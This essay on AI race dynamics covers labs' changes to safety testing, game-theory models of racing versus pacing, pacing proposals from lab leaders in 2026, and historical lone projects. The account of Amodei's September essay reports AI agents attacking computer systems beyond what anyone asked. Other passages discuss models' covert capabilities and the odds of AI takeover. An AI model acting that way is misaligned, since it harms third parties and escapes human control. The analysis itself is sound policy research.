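Anthropic openly relies partly on its models' limited capabilities to argue that they are safe. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, or could change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic's policy also accepts that early safety arguments may rely heavily on what models can't do, as long as the risk is merely plausible.

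The safety that comes from models being too weak to cause a disaster shrinks as they improve, even if no lab ever shortens a test. A lab could cut its testing from six months to a week and see no disaster only because its model was too weak to cause one. The same cut could matter a great deal for a stronger model. A record without disasters up to 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the harm that a race could do later.

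The review provides little evidence about the effect of competition, because it covers one lab and doesn't compare it with a developer that has no rivals. Better methods for detecting misalignment may not exist yet, in which case a developer without rivals would have the same gaps in its evidence, though it could choose to wait for the science to improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not have the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

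### The cases compared

In the table, a strong link means the lab itself cited other developers' actions or progress as a reason for the change. A moderate link means reporters described competition as the background to the change. A weak link means only that the lab has rivals who might have influenced it. The last row is a case of expanded safety work.

| Case | What changed | Stated reason | Link to a rival | Size |
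|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full risk assessments became less frequent | More thorough assessments | Weak | From three to six months' worth of model improvements |
| OpenAI, reported in April 2025 | Testers had less time and fewer resources | A spokesperson pointed to the updated framework | Moderate | From six months to sometimes less than a week, for different models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | Such a release could change the overall risk | Strong, but only for a permission | Unknown |
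| Anthropic, February 2026 | The commitment to pause became conditional | A collective action problem, competition and a lack of regulation | Strong, but for a promise | No known change in days or money |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Eligible customers can use two advanced models without data retention for now | A smooth transition to new safeguards | Weak | Unknown |
| Anthropic, October and November 2026 | Outside reviews appeared long after the date they covered | None | Weak | 97 and 113 days |
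| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's public assessment | The evidence could accelerate other developers | Strong, for transparency | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | An automated system began finding jailbreaks as well as outside testers do | A safety goal it had set in February | None, since safety work grew | 87 days ahead of schedule |

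## Do rivals slow down when one developer does?

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause because it expected rivals to carry on without it. Whether a lab should expect this depends on which game in the two-lab example matches its situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so one lab's pause gives its rivals no reason to stop. In a coordination problem, rivals can have a reason to stop if they notice the pause and believe it will last.

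### How dangerous AI has to look

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when one game becomes the other. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If either does, then with probability q the builder loses control and both sides lose D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the other side loses W. If both build it, each is equally likely to win.

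A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. If that is above zero, it will build even when its rival stays out, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below zero, neither side wants to build alone, and the game is a coordination problem. The switch comes at

**q = W/(W + D)**.

Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing control is worth -90. The switch then comes at a 10 percent chance of disaster. The table shows a side's expected payoff below and above that point.

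| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Only its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does. At 20 percent, staying out is better if the rival stays out too, but a side that expects its rival to build still prefers to build.

The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends only on whether a side would build if the other didn't. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, though the worse losing would be, the more a side is harmed by wrongly trusting its rival.

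According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But a leader might value winning more than this example assumes. One reader objected that superintelligence could save its builders from dying of old age. If winning were as good as a disaster is bad, the leader would switch only at 50 percent.

Restraint can fail here, as it could in *Racing to Ruin*, if the two sides disagree about the danger. A side that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent will build whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20 percent will then build too, because its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't.

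### Keeping pace with a safety threshold

The essay's players decide once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, they can restart after stopping.

A safety threshold represents how far alignment research and society's preparations have come. It rises at a constant speed g, slower than firms advance in a full race. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. As before, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate β.

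Suppose the threshold rises at half of racing speed, α is 50 percent a year and β is 25 percent. For simplicity, assume the risk λ is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace, meaning they keep exactly to the threshold, their profits grow by 12.5 percent a year without danger. If both race, their profits grow by 25 percent a year, but each year they run the risk λ of losing everything.

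Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, with boundaries at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 12.5 and 25 percent a year in this example. The table gives each firm's payoff in multiples of its current annual profit, at a discount rate of 30 percent.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 20% | 5.7 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
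| 30% | 5.7 | 2.9 | Pacing, but not racing |

Pacing does not last when the risk is low, because a firm can abandon it and guarantee itself at least the racing payoff. If its rival races too, the firm gets exactly that payoff, and if the rival goes more slowly, the firm faces the same danger but earns higher profits.

When the risk is moderate, whether the leader should slow down depends on what its rival will do after catching up. A leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold can slow to the threshold's speed, giving up 25 percent a year of growth in its own profit to avoid a 20 percent yearly risk. This isn't worth it if the rival will race past as soon as it catches up, but if the rival will also slow down then, the leader's choice secures a safe future for both. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows against a rival that never will ends up only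 about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make racing the better choice.

When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. The leader alone determines the risk while it is ahead, and when that risk is 30 percent a year, reducing it is worth more than the growth the leader gives up. A firm that is level with its rival can use this by pausing first, because the rival then becomes the leader and has its own reason to be careful.

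Under the plan that supports pacing, a firm that is behind may race until it catches up, so a rival that speeds up while behind may still be cooperating. An observer can tell whether the rival is pacing or racing only when the firms are level.

Pacing can also start too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait for safety to catch up. With a 20 percent yearly risk, level firms in the example would pause if the wait were shorter than about 15 months, but would prefer to race if it were longer.

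Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier, because firms lose less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of racing speed, the boundaries would fall from 12.5 and 25 percent to 5 and 10 percent. In the model, safety progress does not depend on what the firms do, but real labs do much of the safety research and could do less of it.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

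In another version of the model, each firm develops its systems in secret and deploys them after a fixed delay, so its rival sees them only then. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it never closes the gap. In the example, a one-year delay gives the cheating firm a lead equal to half a year of racing, which keeps its profit about 13 percent higher than if the firms were level.

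The longest delay at which pacing survives depends on the danger, because a more dangerous race is a heavier punishment for cheating.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

A lab that wants its rivals to slow down can therefore gain by letting them see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR who work inside a lab and follow its research. Faster detection could backfire in *Racing to Ruin* when firms had little trust in each other, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model each firm knows that the other is rational. Their model also rests on the assumption that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful for AI agents that already work inside labs.

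### Waiting for a rival to go first

A developer might wait because its rival is cautious, but it might also wait to learn from the rival's release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe system. Because labs build their systems in similar ways, each firm also learns something about its own system from the other's release.

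Suppose the market is worth 100 in each of two periods. Both firms' systems share a design that has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe release costs a firm 500 if it has the whole market or 250 if it has half. Tests always find the flaw, so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe system. If one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters. The table shows a firm's expected profit for different sizes of this first-mover advantage.

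| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | It releases early alone | Both release early | It waits while its rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 44 | 30 | 16 |
| 70% | 40 | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 30 | 32 |

If the first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 instead of 40. At 70 percent, a firm wants to release early only if its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If one firm could convince the other that it would wait, the other would wait too. At 60 percent, each firm waits whatever the other does. The same technology with the same danger can produce a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination problem or no race at all, depending on the first firm's market share.

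When tests are less reliable, a firm may learn more from a rival's release than from its own tests. Each firm may then hold back, hoping the other will take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, the firms race when risk is low, make too few early releases as it rises, and make none once it is high enough. A lab that waits may therefore be leaving the experiment to a rival, and it might stop waiting as soon as the rival's release goes well.

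This kind of learning is possible only if the other firm can survive the failure and study it. It applies much better to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice than to an AI that escapes its developer's control.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan quantifies the case where one of three labs nearly halts capability research. That lab cuts the research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, and each of its rivals cuts from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule that held all three labs to 0.06 percent would lower it to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves only 27 percent of that reduction.

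Most of the 18-percentage-point drop comes from the lab that halted. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because most of one lab's share of the danger would be gone. The rivals' response therefore accounts for about 4 points of the drop.

The rivals slow a little because they have more to lose. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each remaining rival has about an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three, and its expected stake grows from 2 to about 2.5 times the value of its existing business. A month's head start still improves a rival's chances of winning, but that improvement now adds about 2.25 percent to its expected payoff instead of 2.5 percent.

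Gan finds that when one of three labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown. But if one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of its computing power, the others cut theirs too, though only to 46 percent.

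Gan's result is pessimistic because each lab chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so no lab can make staying slow conditional on the others doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of condition sustains pacing. But it requires rivals to see each other's speed and react in time, and the estimate of 27 percent is a reasonable warning about what happens when they can't.

### From Davos to the White House

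Lab leaders talked about a coordination problem well before any of them slowed down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would also prefer slower progress, but that foreign competition made it hard to agree on. Neither statement required a lab to change anything, because other companies and countries were far from agreeing to slow down.

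In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry should slow the rate at which it improves its models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan had three steps:

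1. Each lab would give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

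Only the first step was unconditional, and it doesn't require a lab to slow down. But it makes a later slowdown easier to verify, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a lab should offer its rivals a slowdown they can verify.

By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

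On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the first joint text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties. It also does not address speed, which may help explain why Nvidia could sign.

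Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from moving faster. It could even speed the race up if the audits made safety research more productive. Labs in the model would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which would undo 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

The labs that had endorsed pacing kept improving their products. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Later that month Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

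None of this broke a promise, because the September endorsements didn't commit anyone to slowing down alone. OpenAI had probably started work on Astra long before then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab in second place would also race to catch up, whether or not it planned to slow down afterward. Still, public agreement on pacing was not enough to keep developers from releasing stronger models.

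### Two announcements on November 30

Anthropic acted first. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

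Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would make every frontier lab wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

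The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. The estimate is rough because a company might start with a short wait to learn how the rule works.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Because this would be a common rule, OpenAI would have to hold back only if other labs did. The announcements came on the same day, so they are poor evidence that either lab was reacting to the other. The first days of December were also too short a time to show whether any rival would delay its own training.

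### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group used its own model of AI progress and assumed that Anthropic would hold back pretraining but continue its other research. Researchers could still improve their methods and run smaller experiments during those weeks, so the next training run would presumably start from a better position. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

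The same group expects the waiting rule to have a larger effect if Anthropic follows it throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
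|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. It is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

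Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

The small effect also changes how much Anthropic loses by delaying. In Gan's contest, if Anthropic lost six weeks to a rival, the rival's odds against it would improve by about 11 percent. If the real setback is only 2 or 3 days, they would improve by less than 1 percent. Anthropic may therefore give up little of its lead in a delay that adds little safety, so rivals shouldn't treat such a delay as proof that it would accept a long one.

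### Restraint, self-interest or cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. Skeptics had already read Anthropic's earlier warnings about a slowdown this way. Scientific American reported that the warnings could look like a strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing toward it. The September endorsements fit this reading best. A lab that meant to slow down would have agreed with Amodei, but so would a lab that expected the plan to fail and wanted to look responsible.

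Anthropic's delay is harder to dismiss, because the company postponed a training run it could have started. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Embedding evaluators is also a real concession, because they can find things that embarrass the company.

Self-interest could explain some of the same steps. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, and a law that slows everyone would help a leader keep its place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. However, the shares had fallen the week before, and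 the rise doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

The restraint could be real even if the motive were selfish. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, but they still slow down when the danger is high enough and each can expect the other to do the same. To predict Anthropic's behavior, a rival needs to know what would make it speed up again. Amodei partly answers this in his essay, where he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

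Amodei also describes another way for one lab's caution to spread, a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The Accord called for outside auditors less than three weeks after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, which fits this account, though it doesn't show that one led to the other. But a lab can copy these practices without falling behind, which isn't true of a slowdown, and a rival can hire just as well by copying Anthropic's evaluators and ignoring its delay.

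Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in front, Anthropic pulls rivals toward superintelligence as well as better practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a lab in second place can still influence others, though less strongly.

Anthropic's delay looks like real restraint, though it seems to sacrifice little, and its rivals' support for pacing is still mostly verbal. Embedded evaluators could confirm to OpenAI and Google that Anthropic had not started pretraining before January. Without similar access to its rivals, Anthropic can't tell whether they are using those weeks to slow down or to catch up.

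## Would a single project remove the pressure to cut safety?

A project that owned every lab would not have to guess whether rivals were slowing down, or hurry for fear that one of them would finish first. Developers can have other reasons to hurry, and the formal models differ in how many of them they include.

### One team in the 2013 model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, and a team with no rivals wins however slow it is. Its expected payoff equals its safety level, s, so it chooses the maximum, s = 1, and the chance of disaster is zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that real lone developers are careful.

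The published formulas seem to contradict this result. With full enmity and µ at 0.5, setting n to 1 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster without information, and 75 percent with private or public information. But the formulas don't apply to a lone team, because Armstrong and colleagues derived each of them by comparing a team with a rival:

- Without information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. A lone team's chance is already 100 percent.
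- With private information, the gain from a cut is proportional to n − 1, which is zero for one team. The formula also reduces to s = x, which has a slope of 1, and its derivation divides by 1 minus the slope.
- With public information, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. Setting n to 1 amounts to inventing a second team with a capability of zero, which could still threaten the leader by dropping all its precautions.

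Real precautions also cost money and postpone income. In the opening example, the owner of both labs counts only its own losses, not harm to the public. It gains 40 units by testing, because the tests remove a 10 percent chance of losing 400. If testing made it miss a deadline and lose 50 units, it would skip the tests even without a rival. It would also skip them if the delay cost only 25 units but a government had promised to cover half of its losses, since testing would then save it only 20.

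### Why a merger and a common rule come out the same

Gan states the racing rule for two or more labs, but the same reasoning applies to a single lab, which has only the discount rate, r, to weigh against the danger.

In the model, three separate labs under a common rule face the same trade-off as a single project. In both cases, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent. The risk falls because nobody can gain by getting ahead and because whoever sets the pace takes the whole risk into account, not because one company owns the chips. The model is therefore an argument for ending the race, and a merger is one way to do that.

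A merger might be easier to enforce than a common rule. Gan notes that a lab that secretly broke such a rule would still improve its odds of winning the prize. A single owner of all the labs gains nothing when one team gets ahead of another. The teams themselves might still care who is ahead, though, and Forethought warns that teams inside a single project could race each other.

Closing labs can also reduce risk directly. In the version of Gan's model where every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, replacing three labs with one removes two thirds of the hazard at any given speed. The remaining lab can then go a little faster, and would finish in 55 months with a risk of about 4 percent, compared with 69 months and 6 percent for three labs under a common rule.

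### A monopolist that takes risks

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a lone firm has a stronger reason to continue, because stopping means giving up further profit growth. Like a firm whose rival has stopped, it continues until the yearly risk of losing everything reaches its profit's growth rate. Two competing firms always go at least that far.

In one example, the market a firm's technology can serve grows at 30 percent a year, and the firm's share depends on its lead. A one-year lead gives it 73 percent of the market. The risk of collapse starts at a rate of 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year.

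| Who is developing | When development stops | Rate of risk at that point | Total chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, at the latest | 3.5 years | 80% a year | 78% |
| One firm whose rival never gets past the start | 1.9 years | 43% a year | 44% |
| One firm that owns the whole market | 1.0 years | 30% a year | 22% |

The second row shows Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist, which still gains by taking customers from a rival with an outdated product. The last row extends their example to a merged firm with no rival to take customers from. Two separate firms that could bind themselves to stop together would choose the same stopping point as the merged firm, so a merger and a common rule are again equally safe.

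But neither is very safe. The merged firm accepts a 22 percent chance of collapse because it weighs the growth of its profits only against losing them. If the collapse would also kill people who own no shares in the firm, the firm would stop too late for them.

### A rival outside the merger

Gan's model has no foreign labs, but its race between identical labs gives a rough idea of how a competitor outside the merger would affect the risk. Three American labs and one equally capable Chinese lab would form a race of four, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. If the American labs merged and counted as one lab, the race would be between two labs, and the chance would fall to 53 percent. If the Chinese lab joined the merger too, the chance would be 6 percent.

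The outsider's behavior also depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states competing for a strategic advantage. Each state learns more about the technology over time, at an unpredictable pace. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

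Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. A simplified case shows when the trailing state gambles. Suppose it has one last chance, because the leader will master the technology and win in the next period. If it waits, it gets −e. If it deploys now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the leader wins anyway. Deploying is better if

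**d < e(p + d)**.

| Trailing state | Enmity | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 0.6 | 30% | 20% | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Less hostile, equally capable | 0.3 | 30% | 20% | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Hostile but far behind | 0.6 | 5% | 20% | −0.60 | −0.65 |

Only the first state gambles. The same pattern holds in the full model, where the states can wait for many periods. A hostile and capable state cuts corners on safety while it is behind. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the shared danger falls. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also deploy early, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

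A larger lead doesn't steadily reduce the danger. If a merger leaves a hostile rival slightly behind, the rival could become reckless, but it could give up if the merger leaves it hopelessly behind.

A merged leader might also do harm by sharing safety research too early. Suppose its findings reduced the less hostile state's chance of causing a disaster from 20 to 10 percent. Deploying would then be worth −0.28 to that state, slightly better than waiting, so it would deploy despite the risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In their model, once the technology is safe enough, any further safety improvement reduces the total danger.

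*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a trade as an alternative to racing. The leader shares some technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The trade can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A merged project would have more to offer, but merging could also make the gap too large.

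### Spending a lead or provoking a race

Supporters of a national project hope that pooled computing power would give it a longer lead, which would let it proceed more cautiously. Forethought thinks a pause would be especially valuable after AI reaches human level and before it becomes superintelligent.

Gan's formula for the speed of progress gives a rough estimate of how much a merger could extend a country's lead. Suppose the United States has three equal labs that would each finish the takeoff in 18 months, and China has three that would each need 24, so the American lead is six months. If the American labs pool their chips and still use half for research, they finish in 12.5 months and their lead grows to 11.5 months. If the Chinese labs respond by merging too, they finish in 17.4 months. The American lead is then 4.9 months, shorter than before anyone merged, because pooling saves more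 time for the side that had further to go. Both countries also finish about half a year sooner.

Whether China would respond is therefore crucial. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence if the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence hold. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. China might then use sabotage or a limited attack on data centers and chip factories to stop the project before it succeeded.

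Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of such a conflict: China might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or China might believe it could win. A huge national project could hardly stay secret, and its existence would show China how important the technology is. Peace would then depend on the race staying close. This is a problem for the plan to use a lead to work on safety, because a lead long enough for that might also convince China that it had lost. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if each expected the other to, and therefore recommend an agreement that each side can verify.

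In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can cause the race it fears. By racing, it gives its rival a reason to worry about losing and makes an agreement look less realistic. In one of their payoff tables, each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If there is a 90 percent chance that China would race if the United States did, racing is worth an expected 1.2 to the United States. Restraint is worth more if it lowers the chance of China racing to below 60 percent. The two intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the 60 percent is an illustration. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

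Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American merger could provoke China to race harder. If China were already racing as hard as it could, a merger could not provoke it much further, and the argument for building a lead would be stronger.

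Forethought also expects that China would speed up and try harder to steal the American project's model weights. A theft could erase the lead that was supposed to give the project time to be careful. The project might also lose time to bureaucracy, weaker innovation, or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Even if the project kept its lead, a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

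Forethought thinks the benefit within the West could be modest too, because regulation could restrain separate labs and competition sometimes rewards safety. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, for instance if regulation fails or if China lacks the chips to respond. It expects that how well a project is run will matter more than whether there is one project or several.

### Three lone projects in a hurry

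Unlike the lone developers in these models, real ones answer to governments and armies and have to work within budgets. Three American projects give some idea of how much this matters.

The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The work did not slow down, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed it up than after the surrender. They tested the first bomb on July 16, the day before the Potsdam conference opened, after a night of thunderstorms and without warning the people who lived downwind.

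The pressure came from the war with Japan and from President Truman's wish to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin. Rivalry with the Soviet Union played a part in the diplomacy, but the project was no longer racing another country to build a bomb, because no other country was close.

Some of the Manhattan Project's unsafe habits outlasted the war. In May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over a plutonium core by hand, with only a screwdriver to keep the two apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died of radiation poisoning nine days later. An accident with the same core had killed a colleague in 1945.

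The Apollo program had a rival in the Soviet Union. In 1961, weeks after the Soviets put the first person in orbit, President Kennedy called for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the hatch opened inward, so they could not get out in time. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

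Competition with the Soviet Union was an important reason for Kennedy's deadline, which put pressure on everyone in the program. Merging American space agencies would not have relieved that pressure, since NASA already ran the whole civilian program. NASA turned out to have time to spare. It redesigned the spacecraft, flew no Apollo crews for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and still reached the Moon first.

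When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the race to the Moon was long over. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold because low temperatures could stop rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did so to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

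NASA was under pressure to fly more often because it had promised cheap, frequent flights. Competition from Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites added a little to that pressure. But the main pressure came from NASA's own schedule and from a supplier's dependence on its customer, and both of these would also exist inside a single AI project.

These cases refute the idea that a lone project is patient by nature. They don't show how often lone projects rush, because nobody investigates a project that waits and succeeds. They also include some evidence of patience. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger*, and a company in a close commercial race might not have survived such a pause. But NASA stopped only after people had died, and a single AI project might not get the chance to learn from its first disaster.

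### What safety could lose in a merger

A lab with rivals can compare its methods with theirs and learn from their mistakes. Forethought notes that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. To make up for this, the project could create a second team inside it. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two have long reviewed each other's designs. A second team might bring back some of the race, but its managers could reward it for finding faults rather than finishing first.

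Developers also don't necessarily learn from their rivals. In 1961 the cosmonaut trainee Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber. The Soviet government kept the accident secret until the 1980s, so NASA could not use it as a warning before the Apollo 1 fire. A single project that published its accidents might teach outsiders more than several secretive rivals would.

Forethought suggests a design that would keep some variety. A central project would do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share its models with several companies that adapt and sell them. Those companies could discover faults that the project had missed, though probably only after the model was trained.

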